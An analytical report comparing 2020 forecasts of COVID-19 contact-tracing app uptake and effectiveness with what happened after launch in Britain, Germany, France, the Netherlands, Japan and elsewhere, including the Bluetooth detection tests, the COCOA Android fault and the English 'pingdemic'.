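The app released in September 2020 carried the NHS name, but according to *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, contacts without symptoms could not get a free laboratory test until spring 2021. Because the app lacked one of the two main attractions of the recommended version, 51.1% is the fairer forecast to check.

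Wiertz and colleagues called their figures "ideal" rates and expected real uptake to be lower, because every respondent had read an explanation of the app and thought about whether to install it. They did not estimate how much lower, so a reader who took the warning seriously could not tell whether to expect 45% or 15%. They still concluded that their recommended app could reach enough people to be effective.

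In May, some of the same researchers repeated the experiment with 1,472 German internet users. In *Adoption Rates for Contact Tracing App Configurations in Germany*, Buder, Dieckmann and colleagues (2020) predicted an adoption rate of 52.6% for the app then under public discussion, and rates from 30.2% to 69.4% for other designs. The choice of operator mattered most, with respondents preferring an independent research institute to a technology company. The researchers repeated the warning about ideal rates.

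### Surveys that asked people directly

The most widely cited survey, *Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19* (Altmann, Milsom and colleagues, 2020), described an app and asked people how likely they were to install it. It covered 5,995 people in France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States between 20 March and 10 April. Overall, 74.8% said they would probably or definitely install the app, and 67.7% said they would probably or definitely keep it if phone companies installed it automatically. Support was at least 68% in every country.

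Those 5,995 people were unusually attentive. Of the 10,308 who agreed to take part, only 6,166 passed a test of whether they understood the description. When Altmann and colleagues repeated the survey in Germany, people who answered the test questions wrongly were less willing to install the app. The main survey excluded such people, but a national launch has to include them.

The share of people expected to install an app also rises considerably when it includes those who said "probably" as well as "definitely". *Adoption of a Contact Tracing App for Containing COVID-19* (Walrave, Waeterloos and Ponnet, 2020) found that 48.7% of 1,500 adults under 65 in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, intended to use an app, but only 20.8% agreed outright and the rest agreed "somewhat". In an American poll described in *Contact tracing apps for the COVID-19 pandemic*, 17% were sure they would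 use an app and 32% said they probably would. Support was higher in an Irish survey cited in *Selectivity of digital trace data* (Vine, Burton and colleagues, 2025), in which 54% said they would definitely download an app and another 30% said they probably would.

Results from French surveys varied widely. Altmann and colleagues found at least 68% of respondents willing to install an app, while Montagni and colleagues cite two other surveys in which 42% and 44% found app-based tracing acceptable. In *Early Acceptability of a Mobile App for Contact Tracing*, only 19.2% of 1,003 respondents supported an app and half were reluctant. A forecaster who had seen just one of these surveys would have been far too sure of the level of public support.

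The most cautious German forecast came from Blom, Wenz and colleagues (2021), in *Barriers to the Large-Scale Adoption of a COVID-19 Contact Tracing App*. They surveyed 3,276 adults the week the German app launched in June 2020, so they were asking about an app that already existed. They estimated that 81% of people aged 18 to 77 had a suitable device and were able to install the app, and that 35% were also willing to install and use it.

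The more likely reasons for Blom and colleagues' lower figure are that they asked about a real app, counted only people who could install it, and asked two months later. Their use of a random sample recruited offline is a less likely reason, because when Altmann and colleagues repeated their German survey on a panel recruited that way, the results hardly changed.

### What happened at launch

The Dutch app, CoronaMelder, came out on 10 October 2020. *Factors Associated With Using the COVID-19 Mobile Contact-Tracing App* (Ritsema, Bosdriesz and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 4.5 million downloads by late February 2021, or about 26% of the population. The table compares this and other results with the forecasts for the same countries. Unless noted, each result is a share of the whole population, including children.

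| Country | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 64% of people aged 15 and over (April 2020, Jonker and colleagues) | 26%, downloads (February 2021, Ritsema and colleagues) |
| United Kingdom (results for England and Wales) | 51% of the public (April 2020, Wiertz and colleagues) | 27%, downloads (October 2020, Montagni and colleagues); 23%, active users (late December 2020, *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*) |
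| Germany | 53% of internet users (May 2020, Buder and colleagues); 35% of people aged 18 to 77 (June 2020, Blom and colleagues) | 21%, downloads (October 2020, Montagni and colleagues) |
| France | At least 68% of mobile phone owners (March to April 2020, Altmann and colleagues) | 4%, downloads (October 2020, Montagni and colleagues) |
| Italy | At least 68% of mobile phone owners (March to April 2020, Altmann and colleagues) | 15%, downloads (October 2020, from the 9 million that Montagni and colleagues report) |

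Every result is below its forecast. Counting only adults would raise the results by a few percentage points, far too little to close the gaps. Downloads continued after October, and Ritsema and colleagues cite a later range of 32% to 45% for Germany, Switzerland and Finland. Against that range, the forecast by Blom and colleagues would look accurate, but the other German forecasts would still be too high.

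Downloads also overstate use. In the Amsterdam region, health workers asked people who had tested positive whether they used CoronaMelder. Of 29,766 adults diagnosed between late October 2020 and late February 2021, 16.2% said they did. Ritsema and colleagues suggest that the figure may be low because people who caught the virus were less inclined to take precautions in general, and because busy staff may not always have asked. Even so, it measures use among infected people, which matters most.

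Two early results were available to forecasters in spring 2020. Wiertz and colleagues noted in April that Singapore's app had reached 19.3% uptake, and Jonker and colleagues cite the British pilot on the Isle of Wight, where more than 40% of people downloaded an early version of the app within ten days. The island's result was a poor guide to the national launch, although it seemed to support the surveys, and Singapore's was much better. A forecast of 20% for every country would have missed the October download figures by 16 points in France, 7 in England and Wales, 5 in Italy and 1 in Germany. Some of that accuracy is luck, and one country is little evidence to base a forecast on, but Singapore's figure recorded what people had done after a real launch.

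### One British app, several uptake figures

In Britain, the size of the error depends on what one counts. The table gives five defensible figures for the NHS app in its first few months.

| What was counted | Number | Divided by | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads by December 2020 | 21 million | Smartphone owners aged 16 and over | 56% |
| Regular users, late 2020 | 16.5 million | People with compatible phones | 49% |
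| Regular users, late 2020 | 16.5 million | Everyone | 28% |
| Active users, from late December 2020 | 13.5 million | People aged 16 and over | 29% |
| Active users, from late December 2020 | 13.5 million | Everyone | 23% |

The 56% and 28% figures come from *Public Adoption of and Trust in the NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* (Dowthwaite, Fischer and colleagues, 2021), and the 49% comes from *Automated Exposure Notification for COVID-19*. The last two figures come from *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*.

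Some people may have abandoned the app, but part of the fall from 28% to 23% may be a correction to the count. The usage data contained missing and duplicated records until an update on 17 December 2020, and the recorded number of users settled at 13.5 million within days of that update.

A phone counted as an active user if it had the app installed and an internet connection. Over the app's first year, between 71% and 88% of these phones had contact tracing switched on. If the share was 88% at the end of 2020, about 12 million phones had it on then, equal to 20% of the population.

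The British forecast of 51.1% was slightly below the share of people with smartphones who downloaded the app, but more than twice the share of the whole population that actively used it. Wiertz and colleagues therefore seem to have judged willingness to download fairly well. The error comes from treating it as the share of the population that would be using the app, which is the number needed for an epidemic model. The same explanation does not work for the other countries. Jonker and colleagues report that 88% of Dutch people had a smartphone, so CoronaMelder's downloads amount to only about 30% of smartphone owners.

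Surveys taken after launch have a similar weakness. *Drivers of Acceptance of COVID-19 Proximity Tracing Apps in Switzerland* reports 2.4 million downloads and 1.6 million active users in early October 2020. The active users made up 24.2% of people aged 18 to 79, although the counting method tends to miss some users. In a Swiss online panel that month, cited by Vine and colleagues, 47% of participants said they used the app. People who join survey panels are probably more likely than others to install a government app, and some may say they use it when they don't. Either bias would also inflate a forecast based on a survey taken before launch.

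### Why fewer people installed than said they would

Vine and colleagues used answers that 11,801 members of a long-running British household survey gave in November 2020. They found that 83% had a smartphone, 74% had one that could run the app, 44% had downloaded the app, and 36% kept contact tracing on, at least whenever they left home. So 26% had no phone that could run the app, and another 30% could have installed it but did not.

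Surveys also described the app to every respondent, whereas only people who notice a launch learn about the app from it. In Montagni and colleagues' own study, interviewers met 318 health students in Bordeaux in September and October 2020, about four months after France launched its app, StopCovid. Of the 246 who had already heard of the app, 36 (15%) had downloaded it, and only 15 were still using it. The interviewers described the app to the other 72, and 38 of them (53%) said they would use it. The groups are small and may differ in other ways, but the 53% is close to what the surveys found in spring, and most of the students who already knew of the app had not downloaded it in the four months it had been available.

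Some people in Britain meant to install the app but never got round to it. In the survey by Vine and colleagues, 17% of smartphone owners without the app gave this as a reason. Dowthwaite and colleagues surveyed 1,001 people in December 2020, almost three months after the launch, and found that 13% of those who had heard of the app still intended to download it. Installing an app takes longer than telling a survey that you intend to, and people have other things to do that day.

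Delay may have mattered too. Altmann and colleagues noted that Italy's epidemic was near its peak when they ran their survey, and that the sense of urgency would fade. Jonker and colleagues gave a similar warning about launch timing. The British app launched five months after the survey by Wiertz and colleagues, and in between the government abandoned its first design. *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App* attributes the low support at launch partly to this episode, to critical press coverage, and to falling trust in the government's handling of the pandemic. That is plausible, but the researchers first surveyed their panel in October 2020, so they could not measure how far its support had fallen since spring.

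Germany's app came out within six weeks of the survey by Buder and colleagues, but by October it still had less than half the downloads they had predicted. This suggests that delay was not the main cause of the shortfall.

Distrust kept many people from installing the apps, although the early surveys had already found plenty of it. In the five-country survey, 42% of respondents named government surveillance after the epidemic as a reason against installing the app, and people who completely trusted their government were 26 percentage points more likely to say they would install it than people with no trust. Most respondents still said they would install it. After the launch, Dowthwaite and colleagues found that 40% of people who did not intend to download the app said they did not want to be tracked. People seem to have given their worries more weight when they had a real app to decide about.

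In the survey by Vine and colleagues, a third of smartphone owners without the app said they were already taking precautions, such as staying at home, or using another method of tracing. This was the most common reason for not having the app, and many may have been right that it would add little for them. In April 2020, respondents were imagining an app that would help them out of lockdown, but by November people had spent months finding other ways to avoid the virus.

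### What kept people using the app

Support for the NHS app fell much faster than the share of people who had it installed. *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App* reports that 56% of smartphone users supported the app in October 2020 and 29% in December 2021, while about half had it installed throughout the first year. *Adoption and continued use of mobile contact tracing technology* (Horvath, Banducci and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,500 adults in England and found that 41% used the app in November 2020. By March 2021, 12% of those users had stopped and 7% of the non-users had started. These changes nearly cancelled out, leaving uptake at about 40%. People who wanted clearer evidence that the app worked were more likely to stop using it.

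More people began using the app when English venues reopened in spring 2021, because some venues required visitors to leave their contact details and scanning a code with the app was an easy way to do it. By early July, active users had risen from 13.5 million to 18 million, or 38% of people aged 16 and over. At most 13.9 million of them had tracing turned on, so many people who had the app to check in added nothing to contact tracing.

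Wales never required venues to display the codes, so it offers a rough comparison. In *To Use or Not to Use a COVID-19 Contact Tracing App*, 55.7% of Welsh respondents planned to use an app, including some whose answer the researchers inferred from their other comments. *'Use it or lose it' secret to future pandemic app success*, a research summary from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, reports that by September 2021 only 35% of Welsh smartphone users had the app, compared with 52% in London and the south of England. People who installed it at launch mostly cited civic responsibility, but the need to scan codes later became a major reason. Wales and southern England differ in other ways, so the codes may explain only part of the gap.

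The choice experiments would not have predicted this. Mouter and colleagues found that people were less likely to install an app if shops could turn away customers without it, and the British respondents disliked an app that was required for returning to work. The English check-in rule was milder, since visitors could leave their details in other ways. The experiments mostly asked about requirements, and people who object to those may still welcome an app as a convenience.

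By the end of September 2021, after the legal limits on social contact had ended, the number of active users had fallen back to 14.6 million. Tracing was switched on in 10.6 million phones, equivalent to 22% of people aged 16 and over.

### Who was expected to install, and who did

A forecast can be wrong about the total number of installs and still be right about which groups are more likely to install. Wiertz and colleagues expected more interest among Londoners and people with higher incomes, and less among people over 65. All three predictions held up reasonably well. Figures from Vine and colleagues imply that about 25% of people in the poorest fifth of households downloaded the app, compared with about 56% in the richest fifth.

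The Dutch forecast by age was less accurate. Jonker and colleagues predicted 79.4% uptake among people aged 15 to 34, the highest of any age group. But among people who tested positive in the Amsterdam region, use of the app rose with age until about 58 and then dropped sharply. Ritsema and colleagues suggest this was because middle-aged people had more reason to fear the disease. In Britain, people aged 45 and under were overrepresented among those who downloaded the app, as the surveys had predicted, but they were overrepresented to almost the same degree among owners of compatible phones. Their higher uptake seems to have come more from owning compatible phones than from being keener on the app.

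The forecast about ethnicity was wrong. Wiertz and colleagues found that Black and Asian respondents were more interested in the app than white respondents, but called the finding tentative because they had only 66 Black and 115 Asian respondents. With 66 people, the margin of error on a simple percentage can reach 12 percentage points.

Later surveys in England and Wales found the opposite. LSHTM reports that uptake among 321 people from six ethnic minority groups was significantly lower than among smartphone users in general. Uptake among Pakistani respondents was 33% at launch and 22% in March 2021, and only the Indian group ever passed 50%. Dowthwaite and colleagues found that 13.9% of Black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents had deleted the app, compared with 7.4% of white respondents. In the larger survey by Vine and colleagues, people from ethnic minorities were slightly more likely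 than white people to have a compatible phone. Among people with compatible phones, about 44% of those from ethnic minorities downloaded the app, compared with 61% of white people.

Amsterdam's records show a similar pattern, although they give country of birth instead of ethnicity. Among people who tested positive, 20.2% of those born in the Netherlands used the app, compared with 8.0% of those born in non-Western countries.

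The London researchers suggest that lower trust in government explains part of the British difference, and Dowthwaite and colleagues found lower trust in the NHS among minority respondents. Wiertz and colleagues had found that people who distrusted the government's information about COVID-19 were less likely to want the app. That finding gave them a reason to doubt their result on ethnicity, though they had so few minority respondents that they could hardly have checked it. The mistake mattered for public health as well as fairness, because some of the groups with low uptake also had a higher risk of catching the virus.

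## 2020 to 2022: what happened between installing an app and staying at home

Download counts showed within weeks whether an app had missed its uptake forecast. The steps after installation were harder to track because most health authorities could not see who received a warning. Much of what became public comes from people who built or ran the systems, and the retrospective by Masel and colleagues is the fullest such account. One of its writers, Jason Bay, ran Singapore's app, and another worked on India's. Two others hold shares in a company that distributed an app in Arizona and Bermuda. The group blames Apple and Google for many of the failures, and that judgement deserves more caution than the rates the group collected.

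### Six steps, and what the models assumed

A warning prevents an infection only if all six steps in the table succeed. The other columns give the values in the two main Oxford forecasts of 2020.

| Step | Model city, April 2020 | Washington State, September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The infected person has the app | Varied; 56% of the population was enough to suppress the epidemic | Varied from 15% to 75% |
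| 2. The contact has the app | As above | As above |
| 3. The app judges the encounter risky | 80% of contacts between users | 80% of risky contacts between users |
| 4. The infected person gets a prompt diagnosis | No test needed; users report symptoms | Test result two days after symptoms begin |
| 5. The warnings go out quickly | At once | Once the result is positive |
| 6. The contact changes behaviour in time | 100% start quarantine, 2% give up each day | 90% start quarantine, 2% give up each day |

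Neither forecast seems to have accounted separately for users who switched tracing off, declined to share a positive result or overlooked a warning, or for software failures.

Multiplying the six rates together gives a 26% reduction in R if each step succeeds 80% of the time (0.8⁶), but only 4.7% at 60% (0.6⁶). This calculation wrongly treats the steps as independent, and Masel and colleagues expect the true reduction to be somewhat higher. App users tend to know other app users. If they met only each other, the second step would succeed whenever the first did, and the reduction at 60% would be 7.8% (0.6⁵). Trust in government also seems to make people more likely to install an app and to follow its warnings.

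The benefit can also shrink when steps depend on one another. A rule that flags long, close encounters will often flag people who live together, and they usually hear about a positive test anyway. If the test and the warning are both slow, the warning may arrive too late, even if either delay alone would be tolerable.

### Bluetooth on a Dublin tram

Both forecasts assumed an 80% detection rate, which matches what Elmokashfi and colleagues measured in Norway. But they measured only whether phones registered each other at all. An app also has to distinguish a phone one metre away from one four metres away, using only signal strength.

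Leith and Farrell (2020), in *Measurement-based evaluation of Google/Apple Exposure Notification API for proximity detection*, tested this on a tram. Seven volunteers with identical phones sat in a carriage for three 15-minute sessions, swapping seats in between. The researchers applied the Italian, Swiss and German apps' rules to the readings from 108 pairs of phone positions, about half of them less than two metres apart. The Swiss and German rules would have triggered no warnings. The Italian rule would have triggered one for about 50% of the pairs within two metres and about 50% of the pairs further apart, no better than choosing passengers at random.

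Under the Swiss rule, a minute counted in full if the signal lost less than 50 decibels between the phones, and as half if it lost 50 to 55. A total above 15 minutes triggered a warning. Along the tram's aisle, the signal lost about 52 decibels at 1.5 metres and about 60 at four metres. The loss did not increase steadily between those distances, probably because the metal walls, floor and ceiling reflected the signal. Changing who sat in the same two seats often changed the loss by 10 decibels, more than the difference between the losses at 1.5 and four metres.

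The sessions lasted only as long as the shortest contact the Swiss rule was meant to detect, so a longer journey might have triggered some warnings. In a companion study on a Dublin bus, Leith and Farrell (2021) tested 60 pairs of phones, all within two metres of each other for at least 15 minutes. The Swiss rule again triggered no warnings, and an alternative rule detected 5% of the pairs.

Bluetooth works poorly inside metal vehicles, so these results are weak evidence about offices or homes. They matter because passengers can't name the strangers beside them, and that problem was one of the main reasons for having an app.

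Phones seem to have done better elsewhere. *Un nouvel ensemble numérique pour lutter contre le SARS-CoV-2*, published in October 2020 by the French government's scientific advisers, the Conseil scientifique COVID-19, reviews results from Switzerland. Of 60 Swiss app users whom human tracers had already identified as contacts, 23 (38%) also received a warning from the app. In another Swiss sample, only half of the infected people had entered a code to warn others, so Bluetooth probably did not cause most of the missing warnings. Masel and colleagues also report that people who received a warning from the NHS app were between 2 and 20 times as likely as others to report a positive test later, a difference that random warnings would not have produced.

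Masel and colleagues think developers put too much effort into measuring two metres accurately. The virus also spreads through shared air, so distance predicts infection only moderately well. They argue that an app should have recorded which encounters led to infections and adjusted its rule accordingly. The 80% in the forecasts was therefore about right for detecting nearby phones, but it did not measure how well the apps could judge risk.

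### Tracing switched off and results never shared

In an epidemic model, a user is someone whose phone is exchanging codes. During the NHS app's first year, between 71% and 88% of the phones with the app had tracing switched on. Masel and colleagues estimate that 17% to 25% of the population of England and Wales had such a phone over 2020 and 2021. Other people removed the app. In a survey for Japan's Digital Agency (2023), about half of those who had ever used the national app, COCOA, were still using it in September 2022.

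The next loss came when users tested positive but did not share the result. The table shows how many did share it. The British figure comes from *Automated Contact Tracing Assessment* (Schiefelbein, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2022), a report by engineers who advised the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Swiss figure is calculated from numbers in the French advisers' review, the Japanese figure comes from *Industry and workplace characteristics*, and the rest come from Masel and colleagues.

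| Place | Who is counted | Share who entered a code or shared their result |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Users who tested positive | 70–80% |
| England and Wales, late 2020 | Users who tested positive | 72% |
| Island pilot | Users who had received a code | 64% |
| University of Arizona | All cases | 25% |
| Switzerland, July to August 2020 | All cases | 12% |
| Washington State | All cases | 1.8%, later 9.6% |
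| Japan, to March 2021 | All cases | 2.5% |

The figures for all cases are lower partly because most infected people did not have an app. If infected people in Switzerland were as likely as everyone else to have downloaded the country's app, about two thirds of infected users entered a code. Under the same assumption, only 12% did in Japan, where downloads had reached 20.8% of the population.

Much of this variation came from how users got their codes. At first, many health authorities had contact tracers read the code out over the phone, which stopped working once infections outnumbered the calls they could make. Washington's rate rose from 1.8% to 9.6% when the state began texting the codes automatically. In Britain, users could receive their test result in the app.

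Japan began issuing its codes automatically in December 2021. Users registered 3.7 million positive tests over the app's lifetime, 2.9 million of them between April and September 2022. Infections also rose sharply in 2022, but the Digital Agency partly credits the new system for the increase in registrations.

A quarter to a third of users who received a code didn't share their diagnosis. Masel and colleagues suggest as possible reasons distrust, a wish to spare friends an unpaid quarantine, or an instinctive "no" at a stressful moment, but say nobody has established which mattered most. The two forecasts apparently assumed that every diagnosed user would share.

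### StopCovid's 14 warnings

France launched its centralised app, StopCovid, on 2 June 2020. Three weeks later the digital minister, Cédric O, announced that the app had been downloaded 1.9 million times and had sent 14 warnings, according to Bloomberg's *France’s Virus App Has a Slow Start, With Just 14 Notifications*. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, reported that 68 users had declared a positive test and that they had met 205 people whose phones were also running the app, 14 of whom received a warning. Privacy International's *French contact tracing app alerts 14 people in first three weeks* records that 460,000 people had uninstalled StopCovid by then, which O attributed to declining concern about the epidemic.

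The total was small partly because the first wave had passed and few people were testing positive. According to the Conseil scientifique COVID-19, by October StopCovid had almost the same number of users but was sending as many warnings each day as it had in all of June and July. Declarations of positive tests had risen sixtyfold since early July.

The 68 declarations produced only 14 warnings, or about 0.2 each, and a quiet epidemic does not explain why the rate was so low. Schiefelbein and colleagues give an average of 4.4 warnings per declaration for the British app. British uptake was about ten times as high, so with random mixing each declaration would reach about ten times as many users. A stricter rule, fewer meetings in June 2020 or phones that failed to register each other could each explain the remaining factor of roughly two.

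StopCovid's early failure was therefore mainly due to low uptake. Less than 3% of the population had downloaded the app, so if people mixed at random, both people would have had it in less than 0.1% of encounters. A forecaster who knew the download figure in the first week could have predicted that the app would send very few warnings, without knowing anything about the software.

### COCOA's silent Android phones

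Japan's failure was in the software. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, which ran the COCOA app, interviewed 33 people for an internal inquiry and described what happened in *接触確認アプリ「COCOA」の不具合の発生経緯の調査と再発防止の検討について* (2021).

In its first months, COCOA sent too many warnings. It notified users of any contact with an infected person, even if it lasted only three minutes, and iPhone users who then opened the app saw a message that it had found no contact. Many people complained. Local health offices were also struggling, because from 21 August anyone who received a warning could get tested at public expense.

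To fix this, the developers added a threshold, so that the app would warn a user only if the product of four risk values exceeded 21. Japan had decided not to use one of the four values and left its setting at zero. The developers expected phones to treat this zero as a 7, as iPhones did, but Android phones treated it as a 1. The other three values could multiply to more than 3, which was enough for a warning on iPhones, but Japan's settings could never produce the product above 21 that Android phones needed, so from 28 September 2020 no Android phone could show a warning.

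The fault then survived several chances to find it:

- The developers released the update without testing the whole process from a positive result to a warning, because they had no system on which to do so.
- That test system was ready on 12 October. The team tried it out with the threshold lowered to 1, to make warnings easier to trigger, which also hid the fault.
- A ministry official heard in about October that warnings had fallen and took this for the intended effect of the update.
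- On 25 November someone described the fault on GitHub, the website where the ministry had published the app's code. A contractor copied the post into a list of issues on 4 December, but each company thought that judging its importance was someone else's job.

Reports on social media and in the press led the contractors to run new tests in January 2021. They told the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare on 25 January, the minister announced the fault on 3 February, and a corrected version came out on 18 February, 143 days after the faulty one. In its summary of the inquiry, the ministry concluded that the failure to notice the fault for four months was a bigger problem than the fault itself.

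Android phones made up about 31% of the phones using COCOA. The fault affected how a phone scored its own encounters, so Android users could presumably still warn iPhone users, and the app lost about a third of its warnings. The low reporting rate prevented far more warnings. If only 12% of infected users registered their results, nearly nine tenths of the possible warnings never went out. Published figures showed the low reporting rate, but they did not reveal the Android fault because COCOA had no function for counting its warnings.

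England's app had a milder version of the same problem. ITPro's *NHS COVID-19 app failed to ask users to self-isolate* reports that the app launched in September 2020 with the wrong sensitivity, and that until an update about a month later, users whose risk score should have triggered a warning did not get one. Two large national apps therefore sent too few warnings for part of their first winter, or the weeks before it, because of mistakes in their settings, a possibility the 2020 forecasts did not include.

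### Days lost before the warning

Speed was the main argument for the apps, yet it is among the least measured of the six steps. The best figures come from Singapore, which connected its app to testing and human tracing. Masel and colleagues report that this cut the time needed to trace contacts from four days to less than two. Users who agreed to upload their data did so a median of less than 30 minutes after the text message with their result.

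Germany removed even that wait by letting people consent when they took the test, so that the phone could send the warnings as soon as the result arrived. Where tracers issued codes by phone, the codes tended to be late as well as rare, but Masel and colleagues don't say how many days late. From April 2021 an American system recorded how long after an encounter each warning came. Schiefelbein and colleagues found that states seldom published such data, partly because they feared people would misread it.

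In a hypothetical case, a woman infects a colleague the day before her symptoms start. She waits a day to take a test, two days for the result and another day for her code, so the colleague is warned five days after he caught the virus. Ferretti and colleagues estimated that people pass the virus on five days after catching it, on average, so much of the transmission that his quarantine could have prevented has already happened. Her result came three days after her symptoms started, whereas the Washington forecast assumed two days and the model city assumed no delay.

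### Who noticed, and who stayed at home

Users also have to notice a warning. When Japan closed COCOA in November 2022, it used a final update to ask users to send in their records, and about three million did. The Digital Agency estimated from these records that 26.5% of users had received a warning between April and November. In its survey, just under 20% of respondents remembered ever receiving one. The agency concluded that about one user in ten had missed or forgotten a warning, which would be roughly a third of those who received one. The comparison is imperfect because the survey included people who had stopped using the app earlier, but it is one of the few measurements of this step, which the forecasts left out.

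Among people who noticed the notification, the measured response rate depends heavily on what counts as a response. Full quarantine was uncommon. Masel and colleagues cite estimates that 28% of people without symptoms in Norway complied for at least one day, and that 11% of people in the United Kingdom complied on every recommended day. Neither figure is specific to apps, and compliance among British app users was much higher than 11%. Among Dutch app users, 40% followed the advice to quarantine. The forecasts had assumed that 90% or 100% would start quarantine and that about three quarters of those would complete two weeks.

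Smaller changes were more common. In the Japanese survey, more than 70% of people who recalled a warning said they had avoided other people afterward, for example by going out less or working from home. In Washington State, 40% of people who answered a survey after a warning intended to take a test and 67% intended to watch for symptoms. In a follow-up, 58% said they had taken a test and 84% said they had watched for symptoms. Only some people answered the second survey, probably the more conscientious ones, so the higher figures do not mean people did more than they had planned.

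All of these rates except those from phone records are self-reported, and people tend to overstate their compliance. But counting only full compliance understates the warnings' effect, because someone who takes a test or skips a party may prevent an infection without quarantining.

The Japanese survey also offers some evidence on false alarms. Soltani, Calo and Bergstrom had predicted that people would start to ignore warnings after one or two needless quarantines. Yet users who had received several warnings were more likely than those who had received one to plan precautions they could take on their own, and also more likely to find the app a burden. The survey therefore doesn't support the prediction, but it doesn't refute it either, because people who lost patience may have deleted the app or forgotten their warnings. Either would make people who received several warnings look more diligent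 than they were.

These rates give a rough estimate of how wrong a forecast would have been even if it had predicted installations perfectly. The Washington forecast implied that about 72% of risky encounters between users would lead to a quarantine (80% detected × 90% starting quarantine). Suppose instead that 80% of users have tracing on, that the app detects 80% of encounters where both people have it on, that 72% of infected users share their result, and that 40% of the people warned comply. Then only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.72 × 0.4, or 15%, of encounters lead to a quarantine, about a fifth of the forecast value. The true shortfall was probably smaller, because the rates come from different countries and the calculation leaves out partial precautions. It still suggests that the steps after installation mattered about as much as uptake.

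### What a warning cost the person who received it

Most people who received a warning were not infected. Schiefelbein and colleagues estimated that a user of the British app who received a warning had at least a 6.1% chance of being infected, close to the 5% that Ackland and Ackland had predicted. If 100 infected users tested positive, 72 would share the result and about 317 people would receive a warning. At 6.1%, 19 of the people warned would be infected and 298 would not.

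For someone without sick pay, staying at home meant losing up to two weeks' wages over a risk of about one in sixteen, mainly for the benefit of others. Nottingham Trent University's *Financial support and self-isolation* (2026) calls financial hardship a significant barrier to isolating, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found financial support insufficient, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*. Masel and colleagues point out that some European countries paid people to quarantine if a human tracer had called them but not if an app had warned them. They recommend treating people at the same risk alike, however they learned of it.

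Money probably affected earlier steps too. A user who knows that her colleagues will lose pay has a reason not to share her result. The forecasts represented all of this with a single compliance rate, which did not vary with income or with what governments paid. Governments could have raised compliance, so forecasting it accurately would have required forecasting policy too.

### England's summer of warnings

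In July 2021 infections in England were rising, people were mixing more freely than they had for months, and the NHS app sent so many warnings that newspapers called the result a "pingdemic". According to NHS figures, it sent nearly 690,000 in England and Wales in the week to 21 July. At most 13.9 million phones had tracing switched on, so that was about one warning for every 20 phones. Employers complained of staff shortages, and some users deleted the app or switched tracing off. They were free to do so because the app's advice to isolate had no legal force.

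On 2 August the government changed the app's settings. When a user without symptoms tested positive, the app now looked for contacts in the two days before the test instead of five. The threshold for a risky encounter stayed the same.

By the end of September, the number of phones with tracing on had fallen to 10.6 million, up to 24% fewer than in early July. If people mixed at random, that would reduce the share of encounters the app could cover by up to 42%. Warnings cannot explain the whole decline, because most legal restrictions in England ended on 19 July and many people had installed the app only to check in at pubs and restaurants.

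The app had not malfunctioned. The number of warnings grows with the number of infected users and with how many people each of them meets, and both were high. Whether there were too many depends on how one values them. Schiefelbein and colleagues propose a formula for the value of one warning:

value = P × (benefit of detecting an infection earlier) − (1 − P) × (cost of a needless quarantine and test)

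P is the chance that the recipient of a notification is infected. At 6.1%, there are about 15 uninfected recipients for each infected one, so quarantining them all is worthwhile only if finding one infected person earlier outweighs about 15 needless quarantines. Asking recipients to test, and to isolate only if the result is positive, gives up some of the benefit but avoids most of the needless quarantines.

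Hinch and colleagues foresaw that very large numbers of people would be quarantined, and compared ways to reduce those numbers. But their model kept uptake fixed, however many warnings the app sent. In England, users could respond to the warnings by abandoning the app, which made it less effective just as infections were rising.

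## 2021 to 2026: measured effects on infections and the official verdicts

In its first year, the NHS app sent about seven million warnings. Counting the infections they prevented is much harder, because it requires estimating how many infections England and Wales would have had without the app. Published estimates for the last three months of 2020 range from about 100,000 to about 900,000 infections prevented.

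### No trial, little data and unusual users

A randomised trial would have shown the app's effect on infections most clearly. The health service could have released the app first in randomly chosen districts and compared infections there with infections elsewhere. Instead, it launched the app across England and Wales on 24 September 2020. The Isle of Wight had tried an earlier version. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* notes that the island's epidemic improved markedly afterwards, but the app arrived there as part of a new programme of testing and human tracing, and nobody had the data to separate the app's effect from the rest of the programme's.

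Privacy protections left researchers without much of the evidence they would normally use. Each phone with the NHS app sent the health service one packet of data a day, and nothing in the packet identified the user or linked it to the previous day's packet. Researchers could see how many phones received a warning on a given day, and how many recently warned users reported a positive test on a later day, but they could not follow any one phone from warning to test.

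Many health authorities published even less. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* (Sun, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) started from a list of 47 places with official apps. It found reports based directly on app data for eight of them, and estimates of infections averted for only three.

App users also differed from other people in ways that affect infection. In England and Wales, uptake was higher in more rural, less poor and more productive areas. It was also associated with case numbers from before the app launched. Simply comparing high-uptake and low-uptake areas would therefore mistake pre-existing differences for effects of the app.

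### Multiplying outwards from the warnings

The most influential evaluation came from the Oxford group that had made the 2020 forecasts, working with members of the app's own data team. Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021), in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, estimated the app's effect up to the end of December 2020 by two methods. One of them starts from the number of warnings and multiplies:

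infections averted = warnings × share of recipients who are infected × share of their transmission still to come × effect of quarantine × size of the chain of infections each would have started

The app sent about 1.7 million warnings in this period. Wymant and colleagues compared the number of warnings each day with the number of recently warned users who later reported a positive test, and estimated that 6% of recipients were infected. The estimate stayed between 5% and 7% under different assumptions, and is close to the 6.9% that human tracers recorded among close contacts that winter. At 6%, roughly 102,000 infected people received a warning.

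How many people warned by the app stayed at home is much less certain. The British surveys that put full compliance with quarantine at 11% also found that 65% of people intended to comply, and in another survey over 80% said they did comply. Wymant and colleagues chose a middle course, assuming that 45.5% of recipients quarantined perfectly, 31% did so half as effectively, and the rest changed nothing. Under these assumptions, quarantine prevented 61% of the transmission that perfect compliance would have prevented. Counting only the 11% would lower the estimate from 284,000 infections averted to about 51,000, but it would treat a person who broke quarantine once as no safer than someone who ignored the warning.

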